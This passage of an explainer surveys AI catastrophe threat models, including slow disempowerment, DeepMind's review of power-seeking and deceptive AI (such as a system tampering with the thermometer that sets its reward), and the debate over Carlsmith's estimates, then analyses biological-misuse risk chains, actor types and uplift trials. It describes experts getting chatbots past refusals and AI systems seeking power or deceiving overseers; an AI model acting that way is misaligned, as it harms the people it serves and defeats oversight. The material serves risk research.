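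Slow pathways don't require anyone to want the end state, so instead of identifying an actor, the writer has to identify what keeps the process going. Christiano's other story starts from the fact that AI systems are especially good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. People already pursue poor measures, as when social media companies seek attention and end up promoting outrage. So far, people have corrected such mistakes with laws, new incentives and common sense. In the story, those corrections fall further behind as AI systems improve, until human values no longer shape the course of society.

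Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined some power-seeking here as well, but the DeepMind reviewers analysed the story without it. They found that version less convincing in one respect, because people might keep finding acceptable measures, perhaps with AI help, if no AI system is working against them. Society's course might also not be much worse than one set by shareholders or corrupt officials.

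In Andrew Critch's "production web", competition keeps companies automating. Those that automate management outcompete those that don't, and then other jobs are automated too. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people very cheap goods, while boards and regulators lose track of how the companies work. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines don't. The outcome depends little on which job is automated first or which company does it. Readers objected that the danger would disappear if each system reliably served its own user. Critch accepted that this kind of alignment matters, but saw the failure to cooperate on it as the central problem.

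*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a broader explanation. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. If AI systems take over these functions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These effects can reinforce each other. For example, a state that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen to them than to its citizens. People could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system tried to take it.

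The middle of this path could fail in an observable way. Voters might keep control of budgets, courts and the police even after wages had fallen to a small share of national income, which would be evidence against the claim that political influence depends on economic usefulness. A company that used up something people needed would also face protests, lawsuits and new laws. Those remedies work while people control the press and the courts, so their success depends largely on whether institutions weaken before the harm becomes visible.

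In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the catastrophe develops slowly at first but ends in collapse. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a trading error, spreads through connected systems, and feedback then makes it larger. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Once the system crosses a critical threshold, a modest shock can push it into a state from which it doesn't return.

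She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers use networks of household devices against power grids. Economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so trouble in one weakens the others. A society might manage any one of these problems but lack the resilience to manage them together.

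The hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to evaluate, and her account allows for temporary recoveries, so a decade of recovery would not count against it. A sharper version could predict that, as AI spreads, recovery from similar shocks will take longer and failures in one system will more often cause failures in others. If a power failure in 2035 took no longer to repair than a similar one in 2025, and did no more damage to banks or hospitals, the hypothesis would lose some support.

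### Google DeepMind's comparison in 2022

*Threat Model Literature Review* compared ten accounts of misaligned AI by their technical cause and their path to catastrophe. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the feedback it receives. For example, a model rewarded for making money might manipulate a market. The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training situations but leads to unintended behaviour in new ones. Harm then comes from either misaligned power-seeking or the interaction of many systems.

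Most of the accounts lead to misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano's influence-seeking story all involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Nate Soares relies on goal misgeneralisation. In his account, a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields, while the methods that kept its goals in check stop working. Michael Cohen and colleagues rely on specification gaming. A system rewarded according to a thermometer reading may learn that only the reading affects its reward, and then tamper with the thermometer. The group in which many systems interact consists of Critch's story and Christiano's story about easily measured goals. None of the ten accounts describes interacting systems with goal misgeneralisation as the only technical cause. This may be a gap in the literature, or such a path may be implausible.

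*DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the review and a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which sets out the team's consensus model. The team expected developers to reach AGI by scaling up foundation models (general models trained on broad data) and fine-tuning them with human feedback, without many more fundamental innovations. It expected both technical causes to contribute to a system that seeks power, and deception to make the problem hard to notice. Cotra's account is the closest of the ten to this model, although the team did not adopt all of her assumptions.

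The reviewers judged each account by how well it would help them generate and prioritise alignment research, which is a narrower question than whether it is true. They valued clear assumptions because researchers can dispute or remove each one, and they praised Cotra and Cohen's group for providing them. They faulted Carlsmith for lacking a development model, which made it hard to derive concrete research questions, but found his separate claims useful for locating disagreements. Richard Ngo's account describes a specific deep-learning system, so researchers can test parts of it on real models, but it could become outdated quickly. Shah's account covers many possible routes to AGI, so the reviewers found its likelihood hard to judge.

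The review covered only misaligned AI, so it leaves out other catastrophic risks. In a later Google DeepMind paper, Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) divided the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on technical approaches to the first two. Slow decline fits best under structural risks, where a technical fix to one model may do little.

### Whether many steps make the total too low

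Carlsmith's premises form what *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a conjunctive model, in which the disaster needs every condition to hold. Its probability can't exceed that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough, so the probability is at least that of the most likely one. Models can also mix the two:

D = (C1 and C2) or C3

Here D is the disaster, and C1, C2 and C3 are conditions. If Carlsmith's path is the part in brackets, his 5% leaves out C3. He accepted this and described his estimate as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone, so it is a misreading to quote it as the total risk from AI.

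Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), objected to the method of multiplying the premises' probabilities. People are reluctant to give any claim a probability close to 1, so each extra premise lowers the total whether or not the premise is doubtful. This is called the multiple-stage fallacy. To use invented numbers, suppose six premises each deserve 95%, which gives a product of 74%. Someone who cautiously gives each of them 85% gets 38%, about half as much, without having found a reason to doubt any of them.

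A related problem is that people may misjudge conditional probabilities. The probability of the fifth premise is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite tests, laws and earlier warnings. Carlsmith thought things would look dire in such a world, but someone who doesn't fully imagine it may give a number that suits today's world, and so count the same grounds for optimism twice. Soares added that if events did follow the first few named stages, this would be a reason to trust the reasoning that identified the later ones.

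Carlsmith anticipated part of this and tried a version with three premises. He gave 65% to feasible APS systems, 35% to the alignment difficulty and 20% to disempowerment on an existential scale. The product is again about 5%, but this is only weak reassurance because he was used to thinking about the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply is that a short argument can hide conditions that must all be met. Building such systems, failing to align them and failing to survive are separate events, and a person can reasonably be unsure about each.

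Soares put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same three premises, for a total of 77%. His probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second, and nearly five times for the third. So they disagree far more about whether people would keep control than about whether the technology will arrive by 2070. Readers can't see this from either total alone, which is the best argument for keeping the premises even if one distrusts their product.

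To counter the bias, Soares proposed a matching list of everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, which would lower the probability of survival too. Carlsmith found the idea helpful but doubted that every item on such a list would be necessary. For example, humanity might survive with little time to prepare if alignment turned out to be easy. Some outcomes also need more coincidences than others, such as being struck by lightning while winning the lottery. It is still worth writing the two lists side by side, because if the probabilities of catastrophe and survival don't add up to roughly 100%, at least one list contains a mistake.

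### Whether a vivid story makes the total too high

Detail can also raise a reader's estimate too far, which is why Nanda kept his threat models to a few assumptions. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a plainer claim it includes. Carlsmith had some of the same concern about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that the people he discussed it with most were heavily selected for being worried about AI.

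A commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* considered the conjunction fallacy as a reply to people who find catastrophe very likely, but also rejected the common idea that a high probability of catastrophe is extreme and a low one is cautious. That objection seems right, because an estimate of 1% needs strong evidence of safety, just as an estimate of 99% needs strong evidence of danger.

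The best defence of a detailed story is that it stands for a whole family of stories. A reader can test this by changing the details and checking whether the ending stays the same. Critch's story ends the same way if automation begins with engineers instead of managers, so the order of the jobs should not affect the estimate. In Cotra's story, the company releases huge numbers of copies of Alex at once. The DeepMind reviewers thought this unnecessary because a staged release could lead to the same result. But her argument fails without the assumption that companies take only basic precautions, so that is the detail a reader should assign a probability to.

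## Setting out biological misuse up to a release

Biological misuse is easier to divide into steps than an AI takeover because biosecurity specialists had already done so before frontier models existed. Their risk chains run from someone's decision to cause harm to the release of a biological agent. The release is a sensible place to end the first half of the pathway because what happens next depends on different factors, such as how fast an outbreak spreads.

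### The risk chain

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published one such chain in 2020. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises it as starting with an actor's intention, which may be malicious, irresponsible or misguided. The intention leads to an idea, the idea to data, and the data to something physical, which the actor tests and then disperses.

*Report launch* (2023) presents Nelson and Rose's study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The study examines how AI tools affect each step "from malicious intention to a deliberate release event". Nelson and Rose worried that people would either overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. Going step by step let them argue more specifically where the tools might contribute, and helped identify points where someone could intervene. *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), by Brady, Lee and colleagues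 for the research organisation RAND, builds on this chain of steps.

OpenAI divides biological misuse into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adopts these stages to compare companies' policies. The list has no separate stage for intent, which makes sense for a company testing a model, since a test can't measure how many people want to commit mass murder. But a threat model needs that stage, because most people who could learn the necessary skills don't want to use them this way.

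A simpler version is enough for most purposes:

| Stage | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An actor wants to cause mass harm by biological means | People with such aims nearly always choose other weapons |
| Planning | The actor forms a plan that it could carry out | Plans made with the model's help are no better than plans made without it |
| Acquisition | The actor obtains what the plan requires, and nobody stops it | Existing checks and police work end most attempts |
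| Production | The practical work succeeds | People who have the model's help still fail at the practical work |
| Release | The actor goes through with the attack | Actors who get this far usually change their minds or get caught |

The stages affect one another, and real planning can go back and forth between them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that technical difficulty is the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism so far, and that it also partly explains why people rarely attempt it. A model that made production easier might therefore increase the number of people who try, which an analyst who held intent constant would miss.

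Researchers disagree about whether a biological AI tool must be able to affect the chain on its own to add meaningfully to real-world risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it need not, citing a mathematical result from Sandberg and Nelson. If the power of actors follows a power law, with many weak actors and few strong ones, easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

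As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an actor who already has the intent has a 20% chance of completing each of the four remaining stages. The chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If AI help makes two of the stages certain, the chance rises 25-fold to 0.2², or 4%. But if the actor has no chance at one of the other two stages, the overall chance is still zero. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the remaining stages are difficult or impossible for the actor, which will differ between a novice and a trained scientist.

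*The Case for ESM3* applies the chain to a single biological tool. It matches the tool's functions to the steps and judges whether it is "likely", a "realistic possibility" or "unlikely" that each step becomes easier. The ratings are openly subjective, and using words instead of numbers avoids false precision.

### Who acts

"Terrorists" is too broad a category for a threat model. Righetti lists five types of actor, and his descriptions show how much they differ:

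- **Non-expert individuals:** one to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million.
- **Highly skilled individuals:** one to five people with doctorates in a relevant field, and the same budget.
- **A somewhat capable group:** up to tens of people with relevant doctorates, and $1 million to $100 million.
- **A moderately capable group:** more than tens of such people, $10 million to $1 billion, and possibly links to a state.
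- **A highly capable group:** a world-class team, $100 million to $10 billion, and probably links to a state.

The non-experts and the skilled individuals have the same manpower and money and differ mainly in training. If a model helped the non-experts greatly but the skilled individuals hardly at all, that would suggest it was supplying knowledge or skill. A large group needs this help less because it can hire specialists, though a model might still let it work faster or with fewer people.

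An AI system could also be the threat actor. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) includes loss of control among its concerns, alongside expert and non-expert actors, because future systems may carry out parts of biological work with little human involvement. But a person who sets a harmful goal is still the threat actor, even if an AI agent does most of the work.

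If an AI system acts without human direction, the first stage of the chain changes. The analyst has to explain how the system came to pursue a harmful goal, which requires an account of its training like those in threat models of AI takeover. Unlike a human attacker, software can't do physical work by hand, so the analyst also has to explain how the system would get that work done, whether by deceiving or paying people or by using automated laboratories.

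### Which AI system helps

A general language model can explain, advise and help with problems in ordinary language. A biological tool is a model specialised in biological data or design, such as one that predicts the properties of a protein. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 such tools released since 2019. Many serve medicine or basic research. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design and engineering, and sets aside many defensive and analytic ones.

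The tools are usually hard to operate. A user may have to know which one suits a task, prepare the data, write some code and interpret a technical result. As a result, many of them have been too difficult for people without training in both biology and computing. An AI agent, which adds planning, memory and the use of other software to a language model, could do some of that work for the user. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent combined with one of these tools may therefore have capabilities that neither shows when developers evaluate it alone.

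Lee and colleagues tested the beginning of this process with seven agents. Many scored close to 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question was set in a realistic scenario. The agents could operate two tools for simple tasks, though most did so inconsistently. Many of the failures came from mishandled data or other mistakes in working autonomously, and giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help. These results support the claim that agents can get a non-expert started with a biological tool, but they are weak evidence that a non-expert could complete a difficult design.

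The results were complicated because models whose developers keep the parameters private often refused the riskier tasks or had their answers blocked by a filter. A threat model should therefore state whether the actor uses the released model with its safeguards working or a version without them.

RAND's earlier study, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, tested eight agents on tasks at the boundary between digital design and laboratory work. Performance varied, but every agent produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts. Like the tool tests, these results cover only particular tasks within the chain. An agent that does well on them might still fail to connect one task to the next, and the actor would still face the other stages.

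### Wider access or greater harm

AI can let more people do what experts can already do, or it can let experts do something worse. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "lowering barriers to entry" and "raising the ceiling of harm". The distinction predates AI agents. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used it in comments to the US standards agency NIST and credited it to Jonas Sandbrink and to Nelson and Rose, all writing in 2023. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants drew a similar line between risk from "diffusion" and risk from "amplification". According to the summary, having both risks complicates any single approach to governance.

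AI could widen access without advancing biology, by explaining existing methods more clearly to an actor who lacked that explanation. Greater harm requires some new or substantially improved capability. In 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown pathways to biological weapons, so it treated AI mainly as an aid to steps on existing pathways. Biological tools and AI agents have since advanced, so that finding needs regular checking.

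Combining the two effects with the types of actor gives eight different threat models:

| Actor | Wider access | Greater harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual or very small group | A non-expert gets past a stage that would have stopped them, and causes harm that experts could already cause | An agent operates specialised tools for the non-expert, and the result exceeds what experts could do before |
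| Organised group | The model replaces specialists whom the group could not recruit | A group with trained staff develops something worse than it could have alone |
| State | A state without a weapons programme finds it easier to start one | An established programme goes beyond what its scientists could achieve |
| AI system without human direction | The system uses existing knowledge and gets people or machines to do the physical work | The system develops something that no human team could have designed |

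These threat models call for different evidence. For the non-expert in the first row, testers would need to find out whether a person with little training can complete practical work. For the established state programme, they would need to compare experts' best work with the model to their best work without it. A safeguard such as refusing to teach laboratory skills can also work against the non-expert but not the state programme.

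The two-part distinction does not clearly account for speed. An expert team that finishes the same work in one year instead of three has not gained access to anything new, and the harm it can do may be no greater, but it could make more attempts or finish before anyone noticed. The Frontier Model Forum counts relief from operational bottlenecks as wider access, which is reasonable for a novice but fits a state less well.

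The phrase "designing a biological weapon" mainly describes greater harm, because copying a known pathogen involves no design. News coverage often uses the phrase more loosely. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), reporting on another RAND study, refers to a range of actors who could use AI "to design and release a biological weapon". This wording covers every row of the table and could lead a reader to imagine a lone novice with the most advanced weapon, the combination that needs the most explanation.

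Most tests address wider access, and developers commonly check whether a model helps people with biological tasks more than existing resources such as the internet do. Lee and colleagues found few benchmarks that examine whether agents can choose and use specialised tools for sophisticated design. The scenario in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also has to match thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Anthropic threshold is explicitly for weapons that are not novel. A good result on such tests may reassure people about novices, but it doesn't show what the same model could do for an expert team.

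### How the GovAI report limits its scenario

Righetti's report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, is a good model because it analyses only one scenario, "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", and defines both parts of the name. A lone wolf is an individual or a group of up to five people who intend harm and act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

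The definitions determine which past events are relevant. The man suspected of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States counts as a lone wolf, but those attacks were not an epidemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo falls outside the scenario because more than five of its members worked on weapons of mass destruction. A cut-off at five is somewhat arbitrary, since a sixth member would not greatly change a group's abilities, but it makes clear who is included.

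Righetti chose epidemics partly because they are more likely than most other biological threats to kill over 100,000 people. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the actors least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. These are good reasons for studying the scenario first, but they don't show that it is the most likely biological catastrophe, because a more capable actor might need no AI help.

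He then identifies three barriers and names the AI capability that could erode each:

- **Virus Discovery:** the actor has to identify a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic.
- **AI Lab Coach:** the actor needs specialised laboratory skills.
- **AI Ops Coach:** the actor has to plan and carry out a complex operation without being stopped.

The second and third mainly concern wider access, since they spread skills that some people already have. The first could involve either effect, because an AI system might spread existing sensitive knowledge or discover something new. Righetti therefore analyses discovery separately, as an addition to the other two, so a reader can accept his argument about skills without accepting that AI will make new discoveries.

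The report leaves state programmes and better-resourced groups for separate analysis, and lists accidents and threats made to extract concessions among other possible scenarios. Righetti calculates his estimate from the number of possible actors and their chances of success. Because it omits these other scenarios, he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with the capabilities he describes. The omissions do lower the estimate, but if he overestimated how many lone wolves would attempt an attack, his figure could still be higher than the true total.

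### Common faults

The most basic fault is to leave out the actor. "AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon" might refer to a lone student or to an organisation with dozens of scientists. People like the student are far more numerous but far less skilled. A reader who isn't told which one the writer means may imagine a threat that nobody has argued for, in which the actors are as numerous as the students and as skilled as the organisation.

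Another fault is to describe what a model can do without comparing it with what the actor could do without it. In a 2023 explainer, CSET noted that novices can learn basic scientific concepts and techniques from online resources, so a model that repeats them may add very little. The comparison should cover the actor's real alternatives, including textbooks, colleagues and other AI models. But equally capable models can each look harmless when compared with the others, as under Meta's earlier "uniquely enable" test. The writer therefore has to say whether the claim is about one model or AI in general.

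The third fault is to treat biological knowledge as if it were a finished weapon, which mistakes a capability for a harm. CSET stresses that producing a biological agent is a long process that requires laboratory experience as well as information.

A lack of practical skill may not always stop a novice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from examples of model behaviour that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples of guidance are weaker evidence than people completing the work, but they are a reason to test the practical barrier rather than assume it will hold. Brent and McKelvey also support better benchmarks that cover the key elements of success.

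A claim that avoids all three faults is longer and less dramatic. "AI could let terrorists design a bioweapon" might become: "A group of at most five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, uses a general language model without safeguards to learn practical skills the group could not have learned from other available sources. With those skills, the group produces and releases a known pathogen, which it would otherwise have failed to do." Someone who doubts this version can say which part they doubt, and a researcher can look for evidence about it.

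## Testing how much a model helps an attacker

Biosecurity researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better an actor does with an AI system than with the other means available, usually the internet. Some researchers report uplift as a ratio and others as a difference, which can give very different impressions. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4 and the difference is 3 percentage points.

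Nobody can run the whole pathway as an experiment, so researchers test parts of it, mostly in the planning and production stages, and leave readers to infer the rest. Some kinds of test leave more to infer than others.

### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers and journalists often cite SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions about finding and fixing faults in experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

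Low scores on such a test are more informative than high ones. A model that does worse than the experts is unlikely to replace one, so developers used to cite weak results as a reason to rule out serious risk. Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report on lone-wolf terrorism, argues in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that they can no longer do this because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could do the work with the model's help. Specialists write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

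RAND's June 2026 assessment of agents and biological tools required the agents to operate software as well as answer questions. Lee and colleagues found that giving the agents extra biological detail helped with some combinations of task and protein but not others, so even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. But the assessment had no human participants, so it can't show whether a non-expert would get further with an agent than without one.

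### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people play the attacker to find out what they can get a system to do. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who do this for AI companies. Several chatbots gave them detailed and dangerous answers, sometimes after the experts used known tricks to get around refusals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

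Red-teaming is a good way to test safeguards, since a single dangerous answer shows that they can fail. It is a poor way to measure how much a model helps an attacker, because expert testers already know the subject and can ask good follow-up questions and recognise a correct answer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, did report that one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If models regularly volunteer what the user should have asked, a novice needs less knowledge to begin with. But a novice might not be able to judge, as Relman could, whether the extra advice was any good.

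The companies' reply has a gap too, because public information can still be hard to find and put together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that getting a full answer by typing a question is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Red-teamers can't tell how much that difference matters, because they have no comparison group working from the internet alone.

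### Planning exercises in 2023 and 2024

The earliest exercises lacked this comparison as well. In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out, the study had no group that used only the internet.

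In a RAND study published in January 2024, each of 15 three-person teams planned a biological attack to achieve one of four outcomes. All the teams had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans, and the teams with chatbots did not score significantly higher than the others. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this went too far, since the teams had only written plans. The study was also small, comparing about 15 plans, one from each team. None of the plans seemed likely to succeed, with or without a chatbot, which made it hard to detect whether chatbots improved the chance of success.

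Partway through, the researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team that was very experienced with language models. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND took this as a sign that the people on a team mattered more than access to a model. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one team, whose members were also good at reading academic literature.

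OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), also published that January, describes a larger trial with individuals. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered written questions about each of OpenAI's five stages of misuse, and experts scored the accuracy of the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

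The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions and gave the students the ordinary one, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model helps biologists more than students. OpenAI also found no evidence that GPT-4 saved anyone time.

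Critics disputed the statistics. OpenAI had applied a correction that set a stricter threshold for significance, and according to Walsh, the result would have been significant without it. Such corrections guard against chance findings, since a study that compares many outcomes will probably find a difference in one of them by luck. But in a safety test, missing a real effect can be worse than a false alarm, so a stricter threshold isn't automatically the cautious choice. With 100 people, the trial could detect only very large effects anyway.

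The scoring may have hidden how much some participants understood. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that section, even correct ones. This makes sense if the aim is to measure whether someone could finish, because an early mistake can ruin everything after it. But someone who made one early mistake gets a similar score to someone who understood almost nothing, even though a model might easily help the first person correct that mistake.

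Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old, but they gave researchers a clearer idea of what to test next. OpenAI noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. It then began working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a way to test whether models help non-experts with practical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos employees with no experience of such work attempted a practical task. They used either a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, or only the internet. The pilot's premise was that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill, not knowledge.

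Anthropic ran its own trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and found notable uplift on questions about acquiring biological weapons. This finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier uplift studies, including those by developers, sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants and usually tested one model at a time. A real attacker could ask several models and compare their answers.

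### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices a choice of models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and none involved a laboratory. Ten participants had backgrounds such as philosophy and English, and alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually completed one task.

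Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts' scores were available for four of the problem sets, and the novices with models beat the experts, who had not used models, on three of them. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Scores can remain low even after a fourfold gain: novices with models averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could. That could change as users gain experience. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, though that is their own impression.

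A person can pick the right explanation for a failed experiment from a list and still be unable to carry out the experiment, so correct answers do not show that someone would succeed at the practical work. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have used the model better than most people would.

### The randomised laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical work directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

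For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model a workflow for producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and no human guidance beyond safety training. The developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

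The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The core task with the most successes | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| The same task, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
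| All three core tasks, estimated later from pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated later from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was one person, which is too small to show that models are a hindrance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% of people complete all three tasks, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

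The researchers had planned for many more people to finish, assuming 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would do so. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, the trial lost most of its ability to detect a modest effect. The researchers calculated that if models really doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

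Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which runs from a fall of about a quarter, through no effect (a ratio of 1), to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%, so a modest benefit is more likely than not, but the result falls well short of showing one.

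There are two further reasons for caution about the 1.42. The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which gave them more freedom to find a pattern. Multiplying the figure across the steps of the pathway would also be a mistake. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a ratio of about 2.9, but the researchers' own estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32. The 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical new task, while the 1.32 concerns the tasks people actually attempted.

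The trial is more informative about large effects than about small ones. A rough calculation from the nine successes suggests that the true effect of models on the rate of completing the core tasks is between a fall of 9 percentage points and a rise of 7. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, gives a rise of 15 points as an example of a result that would matter for policy in future. The trial counts against a rise of that size for novices using the models of mid-2025. It also counts against the 10-point rise that Righetti assumed in his GovAI risk estimate, though less directly, because that estimate considered science graduates and a more complete piece of work. He reports in his METR post that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

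The participants with models did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and on one core task they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them might have finished with another two months, or models may mainly help with the early steps, such as finding out how to begin, and leave the hardest ones as hard as before. The trial can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for a threat model because an attacker who gets only halfway causes no outbreak, but may have no deadline and so could keep trying.

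### What the trial leaves out

Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The participants had no reason to hide their work. Completing the core tasks therefore falls far short of completing the production stage.

Other features made it harder. Participants worked alone, couldn't ask anyone for help and weren't allowed to study at home. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. But it isn't clear that using them more would have helped, because neither heavier use nor more photographs predicted success on the core task that most people completed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to do something with one's hands.

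The trial's other obvious limit is that its models are now out of date. Participants had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and no public laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. Future trials will have the same problem. Righetti notes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks used in between are a good guide.

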